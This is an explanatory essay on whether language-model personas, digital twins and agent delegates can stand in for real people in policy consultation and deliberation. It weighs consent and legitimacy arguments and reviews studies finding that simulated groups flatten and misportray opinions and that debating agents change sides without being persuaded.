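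The study of 746 people offers a weaker reply than its results first suggest. Participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 13.9 points when an agent represented them, nearly as much as the 15.4 points after direct discussion. But the represented participants still took part, giving ratings and comments after each round of their agent's discussion. People also changed their budgets with the single AI, and no comparison group just answered the question twice, so some of the change may be ordinary inconsistency in people's answers.

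Habermolt is closer to how busy people would use delegation, because its users don't need to know about most of the discussions their agents join. A user might still change her mind after reading the winning statement, but the site couldn't detect this, because it records a revision the same way whether the agent misstated her view or she has a new one. Low and colleagues leave open whether delegation can change people's preferences at all, and suggest asking users which of these reasons led to a revision.

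*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls meeting in person the gold standard for changing minds, citing evidence that it builds empathy and trust, but adds that well-designed online discussions can achieve comparable results. Hidalgo hoped that predicted votes would start debates among people, and never wanted to hand democracy over to "a senate of digital twins". Agents could similarly involve people within a single decision by going back to those they represent when the discussion turns up something new. The cleaner's agent could tell her that the night bus won't reach the eastern edge of the city and ask whether she still wants the exemption. She could answer in a minute, and the agent wouldn't have to guess.

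## The view that no one should be simulated without taking part

A cleaner who briefs an agent knows that it will speak for her, but most of the people represented in a simulated public don't know the simulation exists. A council could build 200 cleaner personas from census data, test prices for the road charge on them and settle on £10 without any cleaner hearing about it. Luo and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, hold that a simulation made this way should not inform a serious decision, however sophisticated it is.

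People who hold this view would allow simulation, which they expect to help policymakers explore their options, but they worry that it may replace asking the people simulated. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), which discusses AI models of individual people, gives the example of a clinic that tests treatments on a model of a patient, Diego, before treating him. The tests may spare him harm, but if the model predicts that he would accept a treatment, the clinic may not bother to ask him. A council faces the same temptation, because consulting real residents takes longer and costs more than simulating them, and real residents can resist.

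### When the model is right

Critics of personas mostly complain that they misrepresent people, but Luo and colleagues also worry about how accurate models could be used. A simulation of the crowd at a large event could show planners where an evacuation would get stuck, but it could also show an attacker where to cause the most harm. A model of how immigrants respond to help with housing and jobs could improve that help, but a hostile government could use it to find out which enforcement tactics drive the most people out. This is the dual-use problem, long familiar from nuclear research and the life sciences. Whether a model helps or harms the people it simulates depends on who controls it and how much power they have over those people.

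In the milder case of the road charge, a model might show that cleaners object much less if the council announces a night bus in the same week. The council could then provide the bus, or announce it and quietly drop the plan once the charge was in force.

Developers know about the risk. *HAG* (2026) presents a method of generating simulated populations from survey data. It warns that people could use the method to exploit vulnerable groups and urges them to use it only for "analytical and benevolent purposes", but this appeal won't stop anyone who has other purposes.

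Participation doesn't remove this danger and may increase it. If cleaners correct the model's mistakes about them, it will predict them better, which makes it more useful to someone who wants to manipulate them. They would therefore need a say in who can use the finished model, as well as in its design.

### Three preconditions

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using large simulations in policy. One is that nobody should treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs. Collecting more data about such groups won't necessarily solve the problem, because the records developers check the model against can themselves result from unequal treatment. Suppose wardens have patrolled the eastern estates twice as often as other districts. The records will show more fines there, so a simulation that predicts more evasion by eastern residents will match them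 well. Once the prediction is in an official report, it looks like a finding, and later modellers may calibrate their own models to it.

Such a simulation should therefore play no significant role in a decision unless its developers have checked it against community members' accounts of their own lives, calibrated it with data gathered together with those members, and stated which differences within the group it can't capture. If developers can't do this, they should leave the group out and say so prominently in the policy record. The proposal doesn't address a drawback of leaving groups out. The council would have a detailed forecast for shopkeepers and none for cleaners, and it might well base its plans on the forecast it has.

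Another precondition for simulating a population is that its members take part. Luo and colleagues object to taking value from people's experience without their consent and giving nothing back. Like the advocates of participant-built models, they expect local people to spot mistakes that technical reviewers miss. Cleaners should help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model, and then help validate it. Asking them to comment on finished results isn't enough. Before the results influence a recommendation, cleaners should receive them in plain language, with an account of the model's limits and a formal opportunity to dispute the interpretation.

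The validation rule is too strict because it counts any divergence between the model's output and the community's reports as a failure of the model. That is reasonable when people report what they have experienced, such as a bus that never turns up, but less so when they predict their own behaviour. Cleaners might sincerely say they would give up driving and then keep driving. A divergence of this kind is a reason to investigate, since the payment records might later support the model's prediction.

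The remaining precondition is accountability. If a simulation leads to a harmful policy, the developer, the organisation that commissioned it and the policymaker can all blame one another. American law lets people challenge some policies that fall hardest on protected groups, but they need to trace the harm to a decision by someone identifiable. They can seldom trace it to whoever chose the simulation's scenarios, outcomes and groups. Luo and colleagues want the official record to name who made each important choice, and someone other than the commissioning party to control the validation. People affected by the policy should have a formal way to contest both the simulation and its use, because otherwise they can't enforce their right to participate.

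They also call on developers to publish reports on how they built a simulation, whom they consulted and how others have used it, and to keep the reports up to date. They think even voluntary guidelines could work, because few people currently build or use policy simulations. But they also note that companies already sell simulated audiences whose workings are secret.

### Lafont's objection to shortcuts

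The demand for participation also has a basis in democratic theory. A road charge takes money from people whether or not they agree with it, and many theorists hold that such a decision binds people legitimately only if they can take part in making it or contest it. The philosopher Cristina Lafont defends a demanding version of this idea in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020). She argues that a political majority can't ignore a minority's view the way scientists can ignore one they have long since disproved. The majority is about to coerce people who have an equal right to make the law, so it owes them reasons that address their actual concerns, even if it thinks those concerns are mistaken.

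Lafont objects to "blind deference", which means accepting someone's decision with no reason to expect that it matches what one would have decided oneself with the relevant information. She doesn't object to delegation as such. A voter who chooses a party because it shares her aims isn't deferring blindly, even if she knows nothing about a policy area such as traffic, whereas a voter who chooses by tossing a coin is.

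She applies this to small citizens' panels with the power to decide. Suppose a panel of 100 residents votes 60 to 40 for the charge. A cleaner who wasn't on the panel may know that it resembles the city, but she doesn't know whether the 60 or the 40 share her values. If she accepts the result just because the majority favoured it, she defers blindly. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, Lafont adds that a government made up of such panels could give everyone equal power and still alienate citizens, who couldn't tell whether its decisions rested on reasons they could endorse.

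A pluralistic simulator might do better than the panel on this test, because it reports a separate verdict for each group and the cleaner can look up night cleaners who drive. If the simulator has a good record with such people, she has some reason to expect that its verdict matches hers. Lafont distinguishes being wrong about a shortcut from using it blindly, so the simulator wouldn't have to be perfect. An agent the cleaner had briefed herself would pass even more easily.

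But the council still has to choose between the cleaners' verdict and the shopkeepers', and the simulator gives the cleaner no reason to expect that choice to go her way. Her group label may also miss what matters to her. Lafont makes a similar point about a survey on whether people accept a citizens' assembly more readily when its members are "like them". Everyone is like everyone else in some respect, and the respondents wanted members who shared the trait relevant to the issue. For this cleaner, the relevant trait might be having a child with asthma, not her job.

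In other ways the simulator is worse than the panel. Panel members are residents who can explain their votes to neighbours, talk to journalists or campaign against the result. Personas can't do this, and a council that debates with them hears only the objections the model happens to produce. The cleaner also gets only a percentage, without reasons. Lafont argues that people can't make a decision their own without knowing the reasons for it, because those reasons determine what else they have to accept. For example, the council should probably restrict diesel vans too if the case for the charge is clean air, but not necessarily if the case is revenue.

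The objection therefore applies to a council that lets a simulator decide, or that treats a prediction that people would accept a policy as if they had accepted it. It is weak against a simulator that supplies arguments to people who then make up their own minds. Lafont recommends using citizens' panels in this way, so that their findings could help voters before a referendum or help campaigners challenge majority opinion. Similarly, if the council gave it access, a cleaners' union could rerun the simulation without the promised night bus and publish the result.

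Her argument also raises a difficulty for Luo and colleagues. Twenty cleaners who help design a simulator are themselves a small panel, and the city's other cleaners may not share their values. The right to contest the result matters more for those others than having somebody from their trade take part. The political theorist Robert Goodin has suggested that this right is little comfort to people who then lose in court. Lafont replies that the losers at least get a reasoned judgment, and can attack its reasons next time. A simulator offers something comparable only if its owner publishes the assumptions.

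### Singapore's Echo

Officials have always guessed how the public will react, and replacing a guess with a simulation doesn't exclude anyone from a consultation. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, from September 2026, describes a case where officials guessed badly. In January 2021 the British government published a poster urging people to stay at home. It showed women cleaning, teaching and looking after children, while the only man relaxed on a sofa. The public took it as a message about housework, and the government withdrew it within days.

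GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built Echo to catch such mistakes earlier. An official pastes in a draft announcement, with any pictures, and gets responses from personas that represent different kinds of Singaporean and draw on transcripts of real focus groups. In one test, the draft announced $2 billion over three years to help employers raise the pay of workers who earn up to $3,000 a month. A persona of a small-business owner complained about costs, regulation and staffing. A "critical intellectual" asked what would change once the money ran out. The officials could answer the owner by explaining the support better, but the intellectual's question was about the policy itself. Neither of these personas represented the low-paid workers whose wages the money was meant to raise.

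Officials use Echo to help word announcements and choose questions for later focus groups, and they can reject what it produces. Citizens see only the finished announcement, so they can object to that but not to the reactions the software attributed to people like them. By the standard of Luo and colleagues, the people in the original focus groups should also have agreed to this second use of their words and helped to check the personas.

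GovTech Singapore's safeguards are principles for its own staff, who should treat the output as "hypotheses, not conclusions" and use it to sharpen focus groups, not to hold fewer of them. Alex Roberts, who works on AI at Australia's Department of Finance, similarly advises officials that they can ask an AI tool to criticise a draft from the viewpoint of a group that would resent the policy, but not as a shortcut around consultation.

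This defence works well for a tool like Echo. A consultation is more useful if officials have already found the obvious problems and can spend the time on the difficult ones. A written record of a simulation is also easier to challenge than an official's hunch, provided that someone outside the office can read it. But a simulation's result looks like a technical finding, so people may be less willing to argue with an official who says that 70% of simulated cleaners accepted a policy than with one who says "I think cleaners will accept this".

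### Simulated focus groups for political parties

GovTech says it can take months to recruit and run focus groups and analyse the results, so officials will often be tempted to stop after the simulation. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen in political parties. If a simulated focus group takes hours and a real one takes weeks, busy strategists will choose the simulation. After several campaigns, the party's staff will be out of practice at telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm, and may not notice what the simulation lacks.

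Their remedy is a set of rules for what evidence a party needs, based on what the party wants to know and how much damage a wrong answer could do.

| What the party wants to know | Internal brainstorming | Limited, reversible choices | Paid advertising and targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which message works better | Personas, with or without real data behind them | Personas based on real data, preferably corrected with help from real people | Corrected personas to choose what to test, then real people before release |
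| How voters form their views together | Real focus group | Real focus group | Real focus group |

The bottom row never changes because Novelli and colleagues think current simulations can't reproduce how people work out a view in conversation. They illustrate the top row with an imagined campaign. The personas like message A best but doubt its credibility. Real swing voters have different doubts about A and respond more strongly to message B, so the party chooses B. It then simulates an opponent's attacks on B, finds that cost is a weak point, rewrites the message and tests it on real people again.

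Here the simulation informs a party's messages, which bind nobody, and voters can reject the party at the election, so Lafont's argument has less force than against a council that imposes a charge. The proposed safeguards mostly protect the party from misuse of simulations by its own members, and voters who are only simulated have no way to object. A faction could keep commissioning simulations until one supports it, so different people should order and interpret them. A separate team should be able to demand another simulation or a real focus group, and outside auditors should examine high-stakes uses. People who join a group that includes AI participants should know this in advance.

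Dual use is a more serious problem here. A party that can simulate attacks on its own message can use the same software to design attacks on its rivals. Novelli and colleagues would prohibit parties from simulating a rival's voters to design such attacks, from using personas to discourage targeted groups from voting, and from optimising disinformation on simulated audiences. They concede that someone would have to enforce these prohibitions. Better data makes the problem worse, because the most realistic models need the most personal information, including people's political opinions.

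### People whom nobody asks

A strict rule against simulating people who haven't taken part does the most harm to people whom nobody consults anyway. Novelli and colleagues point out that focus groups tend to attract people with flexible schedules, such as students and retired people. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, says in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) that focus groups have left out both the poor and the rich, and included too many educated middle-class people. For a night cleaner who sleeps during the day, the only alternative to a doubtful persona may be no mention at all. The rule also can't work for people who are unable to take part, such as those who will move to the city in ten years, because planners have to make assumptions about them anyway.

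Stromer-Galley doesn't think this justifies simulated voters, since she considers the text language models are trained on even less representative than existing panels. She also fears that politicians will mistake simulated opinion for real opinion and repeat it to the public, who may come to believe it. If the council announced that cleaners supported the charge, cleaners who opposed it might conclude they were alone.

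The demand for participation could depend on how the council uses the output. An official does little harm by using personas to decide which groups to visit and what to ask them, even if no cleaner helped to build the personas. A council that wants to cite the cleaners' support in its case for the charge should first ask real cleaners whether they agree with the simulated verdict. It could take the list of simulated objections to their depot at the end of a shift and ask what is missing.

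## Do simulated groups hold the opinions of the real ones?

Researchers compare simulated opinions with real ones in four ways: the percentage of the whole population that holds a view, the percentage of each group that holds it, the direction of the difference between groups (such as whether shopkeepers support a policy more than cleaners do), and the spread of views within each group. A simulator that passes one of these tests may fail another.

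Suppose that cleaners and shopkeepers are equally numerous, and three simulators predict their support for the road charge:

| | Cleaners | Shopkeepers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real support | 38% | 42% | 40% |
| Simulator A | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Simulator B | 41% | 39% | 40% |
| Simulator C | 58% | 62% | 60% |

Simulator A gets overall support for the charge exactly right and correctly shows that shopkeepers favour it more. But its figure for each group is off by 28 points, so the council would prepare for a conflict between the groups that doesn't exist. Simulator B is within three points for both groups but shows the wrong group as more supportive. Simulator C gets the difference between the groups exactly right but shows majority support for the charge, which most people in both groups oppose.

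When a question has more than two possible answers, a simulator should match the spread of a group's answers as well as their average. If half the cleaners rate the charge 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, their average is 3. A simulator whose cleaners all answer 3 gets the average right, but it would lead the council to think cleaners are indifferent when they are sharply divided.

The figure for the whole population is the easiest to get right, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In Verasight's first test, according to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated answers to frequently asked political questions came within four points of the real population figures. The errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Some of that may be noise in the human survey, since a subgroup of 30 people has a margin of error of about 18 points.

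### Eight questions for 640 Koreans

Jang and colleagues compared simulated and real groups in more detail. They used 640 Korean personas, four for each combination of sex, age group, education and region, each with a written portrait. The personas answered four questions about the environment and four about the low birth rate, taken from two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. A persona had to choose between two positions, such as stronger penalties for environmental damage or voluntary efforts by citizens and firms.

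With the main model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the simulated share of a group that chose a position differed from the real share by 29 percentage points on average. Guessing 50% for every group on every question would have been off by only about 10 points. The error was so large because the personas were often nearly unanimous where the public was split. For example, 98% of personas wanted looser income limits on housing loans rather than more homes reserved for young families, compared with 53% of real respondents.

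The personas were no better at showing which groups favoured a position more. In 110 comparisons between groups, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied 10 times, about what chance would produce. They did no better on the 39 differences of more than five points, which should be easier to predict and less affected by noise. Of these, they matched 14 and reversed 19.

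Among personas with graduate degrees, 98% put the environment before economic growth, compared with 86% of those with a middle school education or less. Among real Koreans, the order was reversed, at 68% and 87%. Age may explain part of this mismatch, because Koreans with little schooling tend to be old, and the researchers gave every education level the same mix of ages. However, reweighting the personas to the real mix barely changed the results overall, and the average gap on the environmental questions fell only from 25.0 to 24.2 points.

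The least educated personas matched the real group almost exactly on that question, but not on the next one. All of these personas wanted to prepare for floods and heatwaves before expanding renewable energy, while the real group was evenly split.

To measure how much opinions vary within groups, Jang and colleagues used the surveys' original format, in which people pick a first and a second choice from a longer list. On three environmental questions with eight or nine options, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4% to 8% of the time. Two simulated personas matched on the same traits picked the same pair 46% to 47% of the time.

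The way the researchers asked the questions doesn't explain these failures. They had recorded each persona's most likely answer, which can turn a slight leaning into unanimity, but the gap was just as large when they sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, and when they used the original questionnaire. The other five models missed the population's answers by 23 to 31 points per question, and none got the direction right for more than 51 of the 110 differences. An English version with 256 American personas missed by 33 points. However, all six models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and several were small, cheap versions, so the strongest models might do better.

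Jang and colleagues also built up the persona one layer at a time:

| What the model was told | Average gap from the public, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the respondent | 41 |
| "You are a South Korean citizen" | 39 |
| Sex, age, education and region | 30 |
| Those four facts and a written portrait | 31 |

The four facts accounted for nearly all the improvement. The portrait changed individual answers a great deal without making them more accurate on average. When asked which climate technology should come first, 76% of the personas without a portrait chose solar and wind power over recycling, compared with 12% of those with one. The real figure was 51%, so the portrait turned a 25-point overestimate into a 39-point underestimate. Details of real people helped more with the direction of differences between groups. When the agents had the age, sex, province, occupation and party of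 actual respondents to a poll on nuclear power, most models correctly identified which group supported it more where the difference was large, but their group percentages were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

### Flattened and misportrayed groups

Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson warned in 2025 that language models used in place of human participants can "misportray and flatten identity groups". That is, the models can give a group views that its members don't typically hold, and can make its members seem more alike than they are.

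The Korean personas show both faults. Personas that share only a few traits give identical answers, which is a sign of flattening, and the link between education and concern for the environment is a case of misportrayal. People seldom state their job or schooling when they write, so a model may learn more about cleaners from what others write about them than from what cleaners write themselves. The two faults need different remedies, because adding randomness to the simulated cleaners' answers makes them more varied but leaves them centred on the wrong view.

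Flattening can also exaggerate the differences between groups. Suppose 55% of cleaners and 45% of shopkeepers oppose the charge. If every persona gives its group's most common answer, all the cleaners oppose it and all the shopkeepers support it, so the gap grows from 10 points to 100. *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that in tests by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

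When a simulator flattens cleaners' opinions into one view, it leaves out the cleaner who supports the road charge because her son has asthma. A council relying on it may then offer all cleaners an exemption and overlook those who would rather have cleaner air.

### Twins of real people

Pew tested digital twins, personas that each represent one real person. Smith (2026), in *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys*, reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Pew conducts polls, so it has some interest in the result, but other tests found similar problems. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the simulated approval figure for Donald Trump was about four points off, but the simulated opinions of Black and Hispanic respondents were off by roughly 15 points on average.

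*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of twins on new questions. The researchers started with a public dataset of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited these people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from online privacy to hiring by algorithm, and 1,784 took part. Each person's twin, running on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

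They scored each answer by how close it came to the person's own:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A twin can score high even if its answers reflect nothing specific to the person, so the researchers compared the twins' scores with those of simpler methods. They also correlated the human and simulated answers to each question, which shows how well the twins distinguish people who favour something from people who don't.

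| Source of the answer | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with no facts about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Persona from 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Twin from more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The hundreds of extra answers brought no significant gain in accuracy over the 14 facts, but they improved the correlation. For example, suppose two people of the same age and background rate something 2 and 4. If demographic personas answer 3 for both, each is off by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but their answers are in the right order.

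A correlation of 0.20 is weak. This would matter less for simulating groups if the individual errors cancelled out, but they didn't in the sample as a whole. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly the error to expect from asking 10 people. Adding more twins wouldn't help, because most of the error comes from the model's bias, not the sample size. The twins' answers were also less spread out than the human ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

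The twins expressed more willingness than their human counterparts to pay taxes for better healthcare and more support for government regulation of fees and surcharges, so the council might overestimate how readily the public would accept a policy. They also tended to give correct answers to factual questions that people got wrong. A simulated cleaner may answer as if familiar with all the rules of an exemption that most real cleaners have never heard of, and the council would then expect too many applications.

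The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. If the same holds for a road charge, the council's report would be least accurate in the columns for poorly paid workers.

### Fourteen Senate races

Elections can test a model on answers it can't have read, as long as someone records its forecast in advance. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports such a test in 14 states. The researchers drew 1,000 personas for each state from a population model that matched the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for party identification. GPT-6-sol estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each party, and they froze the forecasts five weeks before election day.

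| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people and benefits when simulated ones do badly, although it doesn't control the election returns. Its figures show simulation doing better than the title suggests. The two methods differ by one correctly predicted winner in 14 races, and much of each method's error is a lean in the same direction. Without that lean, the typical error would be 6.0 points for the simulated voters (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and 5.1 for the polls. Forecasters couldn't have made this correction before the election because they didn't know the size of the lean.

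Votes are also unusually easy to simulate, because most people vote as they did last time and the population model already contained the 2024 result. A simulation of opinion on a road charge has no such history to draw on. The simulated voters were least accurate among young people, independents and those who hadn't voted in 2024, where party loyalty was least useful for predicting votes.

The simulation estimated differences between groups much better than the Korean personas did. Its estimates for demographic groups correlated at 0.79 with those of a large CNN voter poll, and it got the direction of most differences right. However, it made the differences too small, whereas the simulated respondents in Pew's tests made them too large. The council therefore can't correct a simulator by shrinking or stretching every difference by a standard amount.

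### Better personas, on familiar questions

The best evidence for richer personas comes from the two-hour interviews of Park and colleagues. Adding the interviews and survey answers to the prompt made the simulations more accurate and reduced several of the faults that Peng and colleagues had found. Demographic personas agreed with the person they represented only 61% of the time, and with a persona given no information 75% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, agreement with the person rose to 73%, and agreement with the persona given no information fell to 64%.

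The disadvantage of less educated people also shrank. The accuracy gap between the education groups simulated best and worst fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points, no larger than the gap in how consistently people themselves answered when asked again two weeks later. The gap by political ideology fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points, while the gap by religious attendance grew slightly. Few participants had left school without a diploma, so the education result is less certain than it looks.

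These figures show how often a simulation matched individuals. A simulator can match most members of a group and still be far off on the percentage who support a policy. If it matches 73% of cleaners and every error records a supporter as an opponent, its figure for cleaners' support will be 27 points too low. If it misclassifies equal numbers of supporters and opponents, the figure will be right.

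Extra information may have helped so much here, and so little in the study of digital twins, partly because Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, which is much newer than GPT-4.1. But Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got no better results overall, so the questions may matter more. Park and colleagues tested their simulations on the General Social Survey, and much of what they put in the prompt was about similar subjects. A model that predicts opinions on religion from someone's other opinions on religion may not predict what that person thinks of a new charge. Park and colleagues withheld each person's answers to the questions they tested, but the survey has been public for decades, so the model may remember its published results. That can't explain the whole success, because giving everyone the most common answer from the 2022 survey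 would match only 56.3% of answers. Peng and colleagues have published the data from their 19 new studies, and running Claude Opus 5.5 on them would help show whether the model or the questions explain the difference.

Fine-tuning has the same limitation. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model was more accurate than prompting and removed more of the distortions, but it was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions used in the test. A council could train such a model only after asking a few hundred residents about the charge, and by then it might not need a language model. Decision trees, an older and much cheaper statistical method, correctly predicted 72.6% of people's answers from demographic facts and survey answers, about the same share as the best prompted personas.

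Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the 500-question dataset did not improve its performance on Peng and colleagues' new studies. A twin based on Centaur, a model other researchers had trained to predict human behaviour, did worse than GPT-4.1. The much larger training effort described earlier reduced the error on new experiments, so more data may eventually solve this problem. But predicting an experiment's result more accurately still wouldn't show that the model had each group's opinions right.

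### A human sample for every group

Correcting the simulation with real answers, as described earlier, works even on new questions, but it takes a lot of people. The council needs answers from about 96 members of a group to estimate that group's support to within 10 points. To estimate the difference between two groups equally precisely, it needs about 192 people from each, because both samples contribute error. For eight groups, that is more than 1,500 people. Even the largest gain in precision that Krsteski and colleagues found would reduce the 192 only to about 168.

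Checking a simulator takes fewer survey respondents than correcting it. A random sample of 50 cleaners has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is too wide for a published figure but narrow enough to expose most errors of the size found in Korea. If the simulator predicts 70% support and 20 of the 50 (40%) are in favour, the council should discard the prediction. If 33 (66%) are in favour, the simulator may still be 10 points out, but it is unlikely to be 30 points out.

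### Percentages in a report by group

A pluralistic simulator needs stronger evidence than an ordinary opinion forecast because it publishes figures for each group, where errors don't cancel out as they can in a national total. Coming within four points of a national poll doesn't show that the group figures, which users mostly look at, are accurate. The relevant test, which the Korean personas would have failed, compares the tool's figure for each group with a human sample from that group, on a question the model can't have seen, and compares the errors with those of a simple guess, such as 50% for everyone.

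Accuracy should also be reported separately for each group. An average would hide that a tool works well for educated people with moderate views and badly for young people or non-voters. This matters because a council is more likely to rely on simulation for groups that rarely answer its surveys.

The direction of a difference between groups is sometimes safer to report than a percentage. For questions that divide people along party lines, the Senate test gives some reason to trust a simulated result that one group is more supportive than another. For questions like those in the Korean surveys, the simulated direction is no better than chance, and a road charge may well be such a question. Until someone has checked the figures for night cleaners against real ones, the report should leave their percentage blank and list a cleaner's possible reasons for both supporting and opposing the charge.

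## Does simulated deliberation change minds as real deliberation does?

A simulator that starts with accurate opinions can still get wrong how discussion changes them. Suppose the council surveys its cleaners, finds that 38% support the road charge, and gives its simulated cleaners the same views. After they read a briefing and argue with simulated shopkeepers for three rounds, their support rises to 55%. That result is informative only if the same briefing and argument would have moved real cleaners about as far.

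### What a valid test needs

Researchers can test a simulated deliberation by replaying a real one with agents, but they need to compare more than the final results. Agents that move from 20% to 55% support would have the same final result as a panel that stayed at 55% throughout. The agents need to start with the panel's opinions and receive the same information. Researchers should also compare the agents with the panel after each stage, to see whether an error arose at the start, during the reading or during the discussion.

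The test also needs a control without discussion, because people who answer a survey twice change some of their answers, and so do language models. The effect of discussion is then

effect = (change with discussion) − (change without discussion)

If support among the agents rises from 38% to 55% with discussion and from 38% to 53% without it, the discussion accounts for only two of the 17 points. In studies with people, the control group answers the surveys before and after the deliberation but doesn't take part in it. A simulation can use as its control agents that speak for the usual number of rounds but never see what the others say.

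As in a backtest, the model's training data may already include the real result. Researchers can check for this by asking the model what happened and by rerunning the test with the names changed.

Overall support can stay at 38% even when many people change their minds, for example if ten cleaners switch in each direction. A good test therefore counts individual switches as well as overall shares, and compares the simulator with the simple guess that nobody changes their mind.

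### Agents that change sides alone

Jang and colleagues ran such a control on the Korean personas whose survey answers had matched the public's poorly. They put six agents in a debate, three on each side of a policy question. Each agent read everything said so far and spoke once per round for three rounds. Before the debate and after each round, the researchers asked every agent privately which side it was on. The agents received no briefing material, so they could draw only on their own and each other's arguments.

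The transcripts look like deliberation. According to two language model judges, 70% of turns in the first round responded to a specific earlier point, and 94% did in the third. Agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole debate. Depending on the model, 35% to 50% of agents changed sides, and on six of the seven questions the even split became a clear majority.

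The researchers then reran the rooms as sealed monologues. With their main model, GPT-6-sol, the rooms ended in nearly the same place:

| Position, and its alternative | Agents for it after debate (of six) | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Flood and heat protection before renewables | 5.95 | 6.00 |
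| Solar and wind before recycling | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare before a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits before cash support | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Looser loan limits before reserved homes | 5.70 | 5.55 |

Every room started with three agents on each side, so the agents had moved a long way, but they moved about as far in monologues, where nobody answered them, as in debates. In five of the six models, the final number of agents on each side, averaged over the questions, differed by no more than half an agent between debates and monologues. In the sixth, Qwen-3.8-flash, the difference could be slightly larger.

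The other agents had some influence. The difference between a debate and a monologue of the same room was 0.32 agents larger than the difference between two runs of the same monologue. Most of this extra difference came from the question about penalties, the only one on which the personas had been divided in the survey. Discussion may therefore matter more when the model has no strong leaning of its own.

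Asking the agents again without letting them speak changed 16% of their answers but left the rooms near an even split. Discussion moved the rooms towards the answer that most personas had given in the survey. On six of the seven questions, rooms ended close together whether they began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly split, sometimes with a majority for a position that nobody in the room had held at the start. This is the drift towards the model's own leaning that Taubenfeld and colleagues had found. On five of the questions, the real public's view lay outside the range where the rooms ended.

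People also change their minds by thinking alone, so an agent's change of mind during a monologue can be realistic, but people usually need something new to think about. In the American deliberative poll discussed below, a control group of 844 people answered the same questions twice with no briefing or organised discussion, and their policy views barely changed. Among the agents in sealed monologues, which also received nothing new, 39% to 44% changed sides.

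A council couldn't detect this by reading the transcripts. The judges rated the monologues at least as highly as the debates for how well speakers justified their views (2.15 against 1.95 out of 3), and they gave similar or higher marks to rooms in which nobody changed sides. Small differences in these scores mean little, because two human annotators agreed only weakly about justification. Still, no measure of quality showed whether the agents had been persuaded.

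### One line that stops the movement

In another version, Jang and colleagues added one line to each agent's first prompt, telling it that it supported the side it had already chosen in the survey. The share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from 48% to zero. For the other five models, the share fell from 40–49% to 1–15%.

The line appeared only in the first round, and it seems to have influenced agents through their own arguments, which they could reread in every later round. In a related run, agents opened by arguing for an assigned side, and none switched. When the researchers hid an agent's own turns before asking for its private view, 47% of the agents changed sides. Hiding the turns of another agent on the same side had no such effect.

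A builder can therefore make half the simulated participants change their minds, or almost none of them, by adding or removing a sentence in the prompt. Either result could look reasonable to a user, since real people can be open-minded or stubborn. If the council reads that 45% of simulated cleaners changed their minds after hearing the shopkeepers, that figure may mostly reflect the prompt's wording. To choose the right setting, the builder would need to know how often real cleaners change their minds, which is what the simulation was supposed to estimate.

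### The Shin-Kori replay

South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on two half-built nuclear reactors provides a harder test, because it has a real panel to compare with. The government had suspended construction of Shin-Kori 5 and 6 and asked citizens whether to resume it. According to Participedia, an online record of public participation projects, 478 people attended an orientation in mid-September. They then received a 70-page sourcebook, with chapters by the main stakeholders on each side, and met for three days in October. At the end, 471 people voted. *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* (Jung, 2017) reported that a clear majority wanted to finish the reactors.

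Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from records of the first survey, choosing respondents so that the group matched the panel in initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent received its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the respondent's opinion about the reactors. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side:

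| | Before reading | After reading | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
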